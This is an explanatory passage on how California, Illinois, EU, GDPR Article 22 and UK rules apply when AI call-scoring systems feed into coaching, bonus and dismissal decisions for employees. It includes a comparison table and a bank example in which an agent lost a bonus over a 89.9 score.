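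California's civil-rights rules require employers to keep data from automated systems that make or help make employment decisions for at least four years, including the data that went into the system. Deleting recordings after 90 days and scorecard answers after three years could break this rule if the scores influence pay or discipline. The same rules make an employer liable if its system discriminates, and a court can consider whether the employer tested for bias. Illinois also forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. A speech recognizer that makes more errors on one group's accents could therefore create liability even if nobody intended to discriminate.

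### One score, three uses

| | Coaching only | Bonus | Dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk if managers see the score | High-risk | High-risk |
| GDPR Article 22 | Usually doesn't apply | Applies if review is absent or token and the sum is significant | Applies if review is absent or token |
| UK safeguards for automated decisions | Usually not required | Required on the same two conditions | Required if review is absent or token |
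| California privacy rules | Risk assessment | Also notice, explanation and opt-out or appeal, if no person is properly involved | Same as for a bonus |
| Illinois | Notice if AI selects agents for training | Notice | Notice |

**Coaching only.** Using scores only for coaching carries the fewest duties, but an employer still has to tell agents about the scoring and have a legal basis for it. California requires a risk assessment when a company uses automated processing to infer performance at work from systematic observation, and companies have until the end of 2027 to complete one for existing systems. The bigger risk is that managers later use the scores for something else, such as deciding on a promotion. The employer may never have announced that purpose, and the lighter duties no longer apply. A company that promises coaching only should therefore block access to the scores for anyone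 deciding on pay or promotion.

Bonuses are the decisions a company can most easily automate without noticing. The bank's payroll system compared the agent's 89.9 with the required 90 and paid her no March bonus, without anyone at the bank deciding to refuse it. The British rules would probably require the bank to tell her about the decision and let her contest it if the sum was significant, though the law doesn't set an amount. Having a manager approve a list of 200 averages wouldn't change much unless the manager could check how the averages were reached and had time to do so.

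**Dismissal.** The effect of a dismissal is beyond dispute, so the argument will be about the human role. Before deciding, a manager should listen to the calls, hear the agent's account and consider whether the scorer could be wrong. Ordinary employment law in Britain also supports this, because a tribunal judging a dismissal for misconduct asks whether the employer carried out a reasonable investigation. If the bank dismissed the agent because of two warnings, one of them for a fee she had in fact disclosed, she could easily use the recording as evidence, and the bank would have to explain why nobody had played it.

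The Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Until any amendments become law, Article 22 and the court's rulings on it apply unchanged, including to scoring systems that the AI Act won't cover until December 2027.
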